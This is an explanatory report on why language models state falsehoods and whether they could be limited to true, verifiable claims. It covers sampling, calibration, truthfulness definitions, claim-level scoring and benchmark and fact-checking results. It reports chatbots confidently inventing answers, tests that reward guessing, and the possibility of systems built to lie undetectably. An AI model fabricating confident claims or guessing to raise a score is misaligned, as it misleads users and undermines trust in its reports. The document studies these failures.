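# Can language models be made to say only true and verifiable things?

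## How a language model comes to make a statement

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots all run on such models. Their output is fluent and often true, but some of it is false and written in the same tone, so a reader who does not already know the answer usually cannot tell by looking. Whether anyone could build a model that makes only true and checkable statements depends a good deal on how the model produces them.

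### A birthday, token by token

Some questions have one right answer that few people know. One example is the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider how a model might complete the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on".

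Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that developers derive the full list of tokens, the vocabulary, from a body of text before training starts, and that it stays fixed afterward. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). "Born" is probably one token, while a rare surname may break into two or three. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's many layers adjust based on the surrounding tokens.

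This arithmetic produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the phrase "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of others. After "was born on", most of the probability will fall on the names of months, because dates usually follow those words in writing. If Kalai's birthday was not in the model's training text, each month might get about one twelfth, because little favours one over another.

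Now the software has to pick. It could always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), but that makes for dull and repetitive text. Most systems draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, which is what "sampling" means here. A setting with the name "temperature" sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. Suppose the draw gives "September". The model runs again on the longer text and produces probabilities for what comes after "September", which are mostly numbers from 1 to 30, again with little to choose between them. Suppose the draw gives "10". The probability of the whole date is the product of the steps:

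P(September 10) = P(September) × P(10 | September) ≈ 1/12 × 1/30 = 1/360

The model then produces a full stop and a special token that marks the end, and the loop halts. The finished sentence gives September 10 as Kalai's birthday. No step compared this date with a birth record or any other record. Models produce text by sampling from probabilities, in Barolo's words, "not by retrieving facts from a knowledge base".

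OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when staff asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Sampling explains only why the false answers vary. Greedy decoding would have given the same date every time, but that date would have been just as poorly supported.

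Today's chatbots are somewhat more complicated than this. Many can call a search engine partway through an answer. The results are added to the text the model is continuing, and the loop carries on as before. There is also evidence that some models have an internal signal for whether a topic is familiar. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's maker Anthropic, introduces research that found a circuit that blocks an answer by default. VentureBeat reported that familiar topics switch this circuit off, and that this sometimes happens when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, so it produces an answer anyway. The signal therefore depends on the topic's familiarity and does not test the sentence the model produces.

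### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model goes through an enormous body of text, largely web pages, and predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to lower the average penalty. The next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. This also means that nobody marks statements as true or false, as OpenAI points out, and a fluent error on a web page shapes the parameters in the same way as a fluent fact. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a fully open family of models. The version with 32 billion parameters went through about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining.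 With its follow-up stages, pretraining took about 47 of the project's 56 days.

After pretraining, almost all a model does is complete text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, since questions often come in lists. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples or rewards. In its simplest form, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training with the same next-token objective. Barolo notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, while current systems often use millions of examples, many of them machine-made. This training shifts the model's probabilities so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. If enough of the examples contain "I don't know", that response becomes more likely too.

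Human feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is fine-tuning in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Asking a person about every response would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and developers train it to score the preferred response above the other. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This process rewards answers that raters prefer, and raters may not notice a factual error such as a wrong birthday.

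These stages change which continuations are probable, but none of them adds a step where the model looks anything up as it generates text. Changing the probabilities is enough to answer many questions correctly, because the true continuation is also by far the most probable one.

### What calibration means

A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it states or implies match how often its claims turn out true. Kalai and colleagues take the comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician Philip Dawid. One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was good, but a forecaster is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70% of all the days given that forecast. Dawid asked for the same match at every level, so that it rains on about 10% of the 10% days and 90% of the 90% days.

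A calibrated model can still be uninformative and make mostly false statements. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model with no information about people's birthdays is calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, but the sentence it then samples is false 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only that sentence, not the probabilities that express the model's uncertainty.

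Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it penalizes misplaced confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this on the meaning of whole answers, counting two wordings of the same answer as one. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even ones with under a billion parameters. Later training can undo this. One reason, according to Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, is that a common kind of fine-tuning rewards only correct answers, so a confident wrong answer is penalized no more than a hesitant one.

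### What counts as a hallucination

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT replied that it can stand for different things, and that one of the most common is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. One organization that uses these initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

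Claude's version doesn't fit the letters because no word begins with B, and a "privately held" fund that trades on a public exchange is odd. It still reads like a line from a financial directory. ChatGPT's opening remark about context seems cautious, but the made-up answer follows immediately.

Answers like these contain several claims, where a claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. For example, one claim is that PGGB is the name of a fund, and another is that the fund trades in New York. A hallucination is a plausible false claim that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues similarly define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". This definition excludes gibberish, because it isn't plausible, and guesses that the answer clearly marks as guesses. It also excludes "I don't know", a reply that none of the three chatbots gave.

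### Who is asking, and what they disagree about

Errors of this kind mattered less when AI had fewer uses. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, told Gizmodo that five years earlier the technology was confined to narrow domains or to uses such as product recommendation, where people could tolerate many mistakes. Kautz chaired the factuality chapter of a report by a panel of 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The report (AAAI, 2025) defines a factual system as one that refrains from outputting false statements. The panel attributes language models' trouble with this to "reconstructive memory", meaning that they rebuild a fact from scattered information each time instead of fetching it from a fixed place as a database would. The panel names fine-tuning as the main remedy in use, followed by systems that retrieve documents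 before answering.

The report also includes a survey with 475 respondents. Of those who gave a view on factuality, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. Around 60% disagreed that either factuality or the broader problem of trustworthiness would soon be solved.

The survey shows that researchers want new designs explored, but not that they think nothing else will work. Respondents could rate every approach highly, and all six on the list received support. Even if all 475 had answered, the gap between first and second place would be about 14 people. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and only 19% in corporate research, which produces most of the largest models.

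Some of the panel's evidence is also out of date. The panel reported that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic got fewer than half the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, which the chapter wrongly credits to Google. When Kalai and colleagues ran the same questions on four leading models from the second half of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 71%, but the other three scored between 37% and 49%. OpenAI reports that some models come close to 100% on the test, without saying under what conditions. In July 2026 Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM returned to the problem of false outputs in a video discussion that Rossi moderated. The programme, listed in Smith (2026), *AAAI presidential panel*, describes false outputs as still the toughest problem in AI and then advertises "proven approaches",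 beginning with fine-tuning and retrieval.

The best-developed case that no new kind of model is needed comes from OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They prove that pretraining by itself leaves some errors, but they expect later stages to be able to deal with them if developers stop rewarding guesses. On an ordinary test, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point by guessing "September 10" and no chance if it answers "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's score, and developers choose models by their scores. OpenAI's remedy, which it calls "a straightforward fix", is to penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. On this view, hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always decline to answer.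 OpenAI sells these systems, so it has an interest in the flaw being fixable, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Language models have been notorious for inventing references. Yet the titles of books and articles appear repeatedly in the text that models learn from, so by the argument about rare birthdays, models should seldom get them wrong. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how the network represents such facts, and they grant that a plain database of titles would be more reliable. Better scoring could teach a model to stay silent about a reference it has stored badly, but it would not obviously make the model store the reference well. This gives some support to people who want new architectures or explicit stores of knowledge.

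The two camps also have somewhat different goals. Better incentives and steady engineering look promising for reducing false claims, and hallucination rates have already fallen considerably since the early models. Requiring every statement to be true and verifiable is much more demanding. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident can still be wrong in up to one in ten answers, and its readers would have no way to tell which answers were wrong.

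## What it would mean to say only true and verifiable things

Suppose a chatbot picks a date at random for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and happens to be right. Its claim is true, but the model gave that date no more probability than any other, it had no source for the claim, and most readers can't check it. Someone who wants a model to say only true and verifiable things presumably wants more than a lucky guess, and we need several distinct terms to describe what else they want.

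### True, honest, supported, verifiable

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, take a deliberately plain view of truth: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They then define three properties of a system:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
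- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

"Believes" here can mean "represents as true", which leaves open whether a program has beliefs in the human sense. A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who makes an honest mistake, telling the public something she believes but other staff know is false. A lucky guess at a birthday is the reverse case, because the claim is true but the model did not represent it as true.

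A claim is supported if it follows from an identified source. The AAAI panel's report wrongly credits the SimpleQA test to Google, so a chatbot that repeated this and cited the report would be making a supported claim that is false. If the chatbot instead wrote "the AAAI report credits SimpleQA to Google", its claim would be true, because the attribution makes it a claim about the report. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) makes the distinction between support and truth mathematically. The function V₀ assigns 1 to actual states of the world and 0 to all others, and V̂₀ is the estimate of V₀ that the model's evidence gives. A "factual" model outputs only sentences that describe states with V₀ = 1, and a "faithful" model outputs only sentences that describe states with V̂₀ = 1. The two coincide when the evidence is right.

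A claim is verifiable if the reader can use some stated procedure to settle whether it is true. "The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was even" is either true or false, but nobody will ever find out which. A verifiable claim can still be false, such as the claim that Google made SimpleQA.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several of these kinds of failure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as confident incorrectness, which is close to the meaning used here. The paper also re-evaluated 14 methods from this literature on two models and found that they mostly measure expressed uncertainty, giving higher hallucination scores to replies such as "I don't know" than to confident errors. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a hallucination.

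### Seven awkward questions

Kalai's unlisted birthday is a simple example of a fact that he can check but an ordinary reader can't. A system limited to verifiable claims should not give the date, even if its training data contained it, unless it can point the reader to a record. It could say that it had searched certain named sites and found nothing, since the reader can repeat the search.

Forecasts are harder to verify. "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" is true or false, but no procedure can settle it today. "There is a 70% chance of rain" is harder still, because tomorrow's weather won't settle it either. Evans and colleagues suggest that people who judge such statements should make their own estimate, for example from typical weather in the area at that time of year, and compare the two. This tests whether the forecast was reasonable, not whether it was true. A system that must stick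 to verifiable claims can still give the evidence, for example that it rained in Leeds on that date in 21 of the last 30 years, with a link to the records.

Evans and colleagues also mention the vague statement "It will happen around 2pm". The statement is true if the event happens at 2:05 and false if it happens at 5:00, but there is no agreed answer for 2:25. A system can also use vagueness to lower its error rate, by replacing "at 2pm" with "in the afternoon" and then with "at some point".

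Facts can change after a model is trained, so a model trained before an election may name the old prime minister. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), calling an output a hallucination requires first specifying a reference world, the inputs the model could see, and a "conflict policy", a rule for which source takes precedence when they disagree. The old name is an error if the reference world is today's and a current news page takes precedence over the training data, but it is correct if the user asked for a summary of last year's article. Including a date in the claim avoids much of this problem, since "X was prime minister on 1 May" stays true after the office changes hands.

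Philosophers disagree about whether there is even a fact to get right in a contested moral judgement such as "eating meat is wrong", and no procedure will settle such a judgement to every reader's satisfaction. Evans and colleagues discuss the related problem of disputed factual questions, such as whether minimum wages raise unemployment. They would let a system take a side if it expresses suitable doubt. They also point out that a system confined to easily checked statements could still report surveys of economists and summarize the arguments, as a knowledgeable journalist would. A system can do the same in ethics by reporting, for example, that Peter Singer argues that most meat eating is wrong, which a reader can check in his books.

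The goal mostly doesn't apply to fiction. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, suggests that a model's outputs can be true or false only when they respond to a request for facts (Fisher (2024)). Someone who asks for a story doesn't expect reliable information. But a question about an existing story does have a right answer. A chatbot that says Sherlock Holmes lives in Leeds is wrong, because he lives in Baker Street in Conan Doyle's books.

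The last case is a literally true answer that misleads. A car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a car has had only one previous owner, which is true and easy to verify, but the owner was a car-hire firm and hundreds of strangers have driven it. Evans and colleagues distinguish "narrow" truthfulness, which only means avoiding falsehoods, from "broad" truthfulness, which also includes being clear and not using true statements to mislead. They target the narrow kind because the broad kind is too vague to enforce. Their remedy for misleading truths is to ask the system follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". The customer could ask, "Would I significantly change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" But this works only for customers who are already suspicious, and the reply is a prediction that they can't easily check.

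### Splitting an answer into claims

A single verdict is too crude for an answer that mixes true and false claims. The best-known way round this comes from Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Their method breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares each one with a chosen knowledge source. For an answer y, the score is

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

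and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts to which it responds. The score measures support relative to one source, so it inherits any mistakes in that source.

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), which presents a system for correcting text as a model writes it, gives an example of a sentence that needs splitting. The sentence says that Shin Jea-hwan is an artistic gymnast, was born on November 2, 1998, and was raised by a family of travelling circus performers. The system turns each of these claims into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?", and labels each claim true, false or not enough information. Suppose the evidence confirmed the profession, contradicted the date and didn't mention a circus. FActScore would give the sentence one third, counting the wrong date and the uncheckable childhood the same. Both fail the goal of saying only true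 and verifiable things, but the date is false, while the circus story may be true.

Splitting has other problems. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: there is no room for debate about whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The second is unrealistic for many uses. A medical answer with nine correct claims about a drug's history and one wrong dose scores 90%.

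Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the links between them. "The minister resigned because the newspaper published the letters" might become "the minister resigned" and "the newspaper published the letters". Both could be true even if the minister resigned because of ill health. A careful splitter would keep the causal link as a third claim, but that claim is harder to check than the other two and is probably what the reader wanted to know. Splitting also can't catch the problem with the answer about the one-owner car, because every claim in that answer is true.

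### Why silence has to count against a system

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (how much of what the model wrote has support) and ignores recall (how much of what it should have written is there). A model that abstains often or writes very little can therefore get a higher score. Evans and colleagues also point out that, under their definitions, a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is truthful, honest and undeluded.

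A model that states only tautologies would meet this standard almost as easily as one that says nothing. "Either it will rain in Leeds tomorrow or it won't" is true, and anyone can verify it by thinking for a moment. The same goes for "Kalai's birthday falls between January 1 and December 31", which looks like an answer but rules out no dates.

The goal therefore needs a condition on coverage, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. In logic, a deductive system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them. Evans and colleagues compare the truth of an AI system's statements to soundness, and its readiness to state truths when asked to completeness. Nobody expects an AI system to know everything, so in practice the condition should require some stated level of coverage.

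Two rules help prevent a system's coverage from being inflated. First, the questions must be fixed beforehand, because otherwise the developer can choose ones that are easy for the system. A pocket calculator, for example, has excellent coverage of arithmetic but none of history. Second, the rules must define what counts as an answer. If the question asks for a day and a month, "some time in the year" counts as abstaining, and so does a guess with so many qualifications that it makes no definite claim.

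One system can be more accurate than another but answer far fewer questions. A system that answers only 10 questions out of 1,000 and gets all 10 right makes no errors, while one that answers 900 and gets 891 right has a 1% error rate. A student would probably choose the second, and a pharmacist might choose neither. People need to know both coverage and accuracy to make that choice.

### Negligent falsehoods

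Evans and colleagues consider perfect truthfulness impossible in practice, so they propose a weaker standard that bans "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard refers to likelihood because the people enforcing it often won't know which statements are false. It exempts errors the system couldn't feasibly have recognized because it seems unfair to penalize a system for a false statement when all the available information pointed towards it.

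Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in that field. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant. There is no single threshold for acceptable risk. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still breach the standard if its wording suggests far more confidence than that.

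Claude's expansion of PGGB looks negligent because it didn't fit the initials, which AI systems in November 2025 could easily check. A chatbot that repeated a date from a skilfully forged birth certificate would have said something false without being negligent. As AI improves, more errors become avoidable, so the standard becomes stricter even if its wording stays the same.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on honesty alone, though it may seem the more natural requirement because people ask it of each other. Checking honesty requires a way to tell what a system believes, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected could make it hard to interpret. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could also produce a system that believes the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Checking statements against the world avoids both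 problems.

Someone has to judge what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship or propaganda. Partly for this reason, they would focus on severe falsehoods and allow almost any view stated with enough doubt. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. The danger is that systems would add caveats to every sentence and people would learn to ignore them. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge less. That seems right, but the same preference could also reward systems that are confidently wrong.

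The negligence standard is a sensible rule for companies. But it falls short of the goal in this report's title, because a system could meet it and still state many falsehoods that nobody could have been expected to catch.

### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

One well-known argument implies that trying to make chatbots say only true and verifiable things rests on a misunderstanding of what they are. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published it in 2024, building on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguishes lying, which misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, from bullshit, which misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Bullshit "need not be false", as Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who tells a crowd that its people make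 the town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who produces a sentence with indifference to its truth is bullshitting, even without any intention to mislead people about what they are doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this weaker form "soft bullshit".
2. Developers design ChatGPT to produce likely, humanlike text. True sentences may come out more often than chance, but only because people write true sentences more often than chance.
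3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and so they aim at sounding like a person.
4. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and its output is bullshit even when it is right.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may also produce "hard" bullshit, since its function is to seem like a speaker with beliefs and purposes.

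The first half of premise 3 may be too broad, because a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate this objection and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts. Fisher thinks this only shifts the problem to whether ChatGPT says anything at all. On the standard view, saying something requires the right kind of intention, which is why wind in the trees doesn't tell anyone to hush, even if it makes that sound. If a chatbot has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

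Fisher therefore leaves mental states out of her definition. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a request for facts with content that can be true or false, without having assessed whether it is true. A plain language model does this by default, but one that checks its draft against outside sources or passes the question to a database does not. Under this definition, whether a system bullshits depends on how people have built it, which they can change.

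Fisher's own illustration is weak, though her definition doesn't depend on it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed account of a summer event in 1992. In November it responded to the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. At first this looked to Fisher like a new checking step, but she notes that other users were still getting invented accounts, and random sampling could produce the same contrast.

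Premise 2 describes pretraining well. It is less convincing for models later fine-tuned with rewards for correct answers, because truth (or at least agreement with an answer key) then directly affects which outputs become more likely. Bouyamourn has a theorem that applies to pretraining and looks like a rigorous version of the premise. If a different candidate had won the 2020 US election but the training text and the prompt were the same, the model's most probable sentence would also be the same, because the model's computation uses only text about the result, not the result itself. So nothing guarantees that the sentence is true.

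This is correct, but it applies equally to a historian, who would write the same book if the past had been different but the archive were the same. In reality, a different election result would have led reporters to write different articles, and the model would have learned from those. The theorem rules out a guarantee, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model that is never wrong, but it doesn't show that the model's output is unconnected to the facts.

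The conclusion also matters less than it seems to, because whether a system is indifferent to the truth doesn't determine how often its claims are true. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, but people rely on it because its reading changes when the temperature does. Conversely, Fisher accepts that a system can pass her test while using bad sources and producing false output, as long as some check takes place.

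### The goal, stated exactly

Fix a set Q of questions that ask for facts, a date on which the answers are to hold, and the level of detail that counts as an answer. Count every claim that the system states as fact. Stories and clearly marked guesses don't count as claims, and they don't count as answers either. A system meets the strict goal on Q if:

1. no reply that it can produce to a question in Q, however the random draws fall, contains a false claim;
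2. each claim comes with a procedure that the reader can carry out and that would settle whether the claim is true, such as looking up a source, repeating a calculation or running a proof checker;
3. it answers at least a share κ of the questions in Q.

The graded goal keeps the second and third conditions but relaxes the first, allowing at most a share ε of all the claims in the system's replies to Q to be false. With κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the system must answer at least nine in ten questions, and at most one in a hundred of its claims may be false. Both versions of the goal concern narrow truthfulness, so the dealer's chatbot with the one-owner car could meet either.

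## From mostly right to always right

Asking each question once can't show that a system meets the strict goal, because its answers vary randomly and another try might produce a false claim. Two chatbots can have the same accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but differ in reliability, which means giving the right answer every time, both on repeated tries and when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Suppose both average 90 right answers on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong, while the second has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If someone asks each question four times, the first gets all four tries right on 90 questions, but the second does so on only about 66, because 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

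### How often the best models state false facts

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that never answers gets 0, and so does one that is right and wrong equally often. Jackson, Keating and colleagues penalize wrong answers because, they argue, most tests reward guessing over abstention, a criticism OpenAI also makes.

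On Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, the leading model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though version 1.1, from October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 at its highest setting, with 79% of its answers right. Models score almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain the improvement.

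The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have got about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrong. On the remaining 9% it abstained or gave only a partial answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which leaves out the right answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

For Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, or 57%. So when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. The 57% is a share of those cases only, not of all its answers.

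Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4% at its medium setting. At its high setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it got 58% of the questions right, with a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. The earlier Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right, with a rate of 4% and a net score of 46. These percentages give approximate results for 1,000 questions:

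| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 45 | 375 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |

None of the three meets the graded goal with κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Fable 5.2 answers just about enough questions, but its error rate is 13 times the limit. Argon answers only half the questions, and its error rate is four times the limit.

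Which model is nearer the goal depends on how bad a false answer is. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does λ times as much harm, Fable 5.2 scores 790 − 120λ and Argon scores 480 − 20λ, so Argon scores higher when λ is above 3.1. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.2 when λ is above about 2.8. For a system that is supposed to say only true things, a false answer surely does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, so Argon and Carbon are nearer the goal. A student revising for a quiz might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2.

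As with FActScore, a model can get a good hallucination rate by saying very little. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. Models of this size can't store many obscure facts, so they presumably get low rates by declining most questions.

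### Easy questions, asked again and again

AA-Omniscience is deliberately hard, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but need the same skill. An original was included only if at least three of four people solved it without tools, which typically took them about a minute.

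The researchers, who work at Google, gave each model every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this across the four prompts gives the family score, the chance that all 16 answers are right. Suppose a model gets three prompts right on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) is 5/15, so its family score is only 33%.

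The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 was only about four points less accurate on a single try, at 93.4%, but its family score was 73.7%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, since in nearly every family they succeed at least once in 16 tries. This is a lenient standard, because a model can meet it by solving only one of a family's four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures seem better explained by a lack of ability on particular prompts. Its chance of at least one right answer in four tries at a prompt was 97.9%, almost the same as its chance on one try, so trying again hardly ever helped. Like the steady chatbot, it gets a few prompts wrong every time. Across all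 the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts they failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts they sometimes got right.

On this test, users mostly can't learn where to expect steady errors, which makes those errors harder to deal with. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. A user who gets right answers from a chatbot on three similar questions therefore learns rather little about whether it will get the fourth right.

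Errors in seeing, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less worrying for written facts. The top nine models had family scores of 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with images. The failure rates are also higher than they would be on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. People got 91% of the originals right on a single attempt, but nobody measured how often the same person would get all 16 answers right.

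A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, has more to do with truth. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise in the question.

### Ordinary questions about rules and elections

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested reliability over time by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report from this 2026 project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact checkers marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

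Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland but not in England, so "you have to pay for prescriptions" is right or wrong depending on where the user lives. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent.

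Chatbots get some questions about how to vote wrong, even though election officials publish the answers. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics, and 14% of their answers were wrong or outdated. McQue (2026) describes the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary web version gave comparable results.

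This ranking has little in common with the AA-Omniscience ranking, where a Claude model recalls the most facts. The tests measure different things, and the products may differ in how they search the web and handle election questions. A model's score for recalling obscure facts is evidently a poor guide to whether it will give someone the right deadline for a postal ballot.

A voter can tolerate some errors if the answer links to the official rules. The States United Democracy Center, an American elections organization, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. The other answers failed on verifiability, even when they were true.

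### How errors add up

Error rates also depend on what the tester counts. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This isn't necessarily worse than the 14% for voting logistics, because an answer about election news may contain many claims, and one false claim puts it in the 36%. If each answer had 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 2.2% per claim would produce that figure.

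If each claim in an answer is independently true with probability p, then all n claims are true with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%. So a system could meet the graded goal, with one claim in a hundred false, and still make at least one false claim in nearly two thirds of its 100-claim answers.

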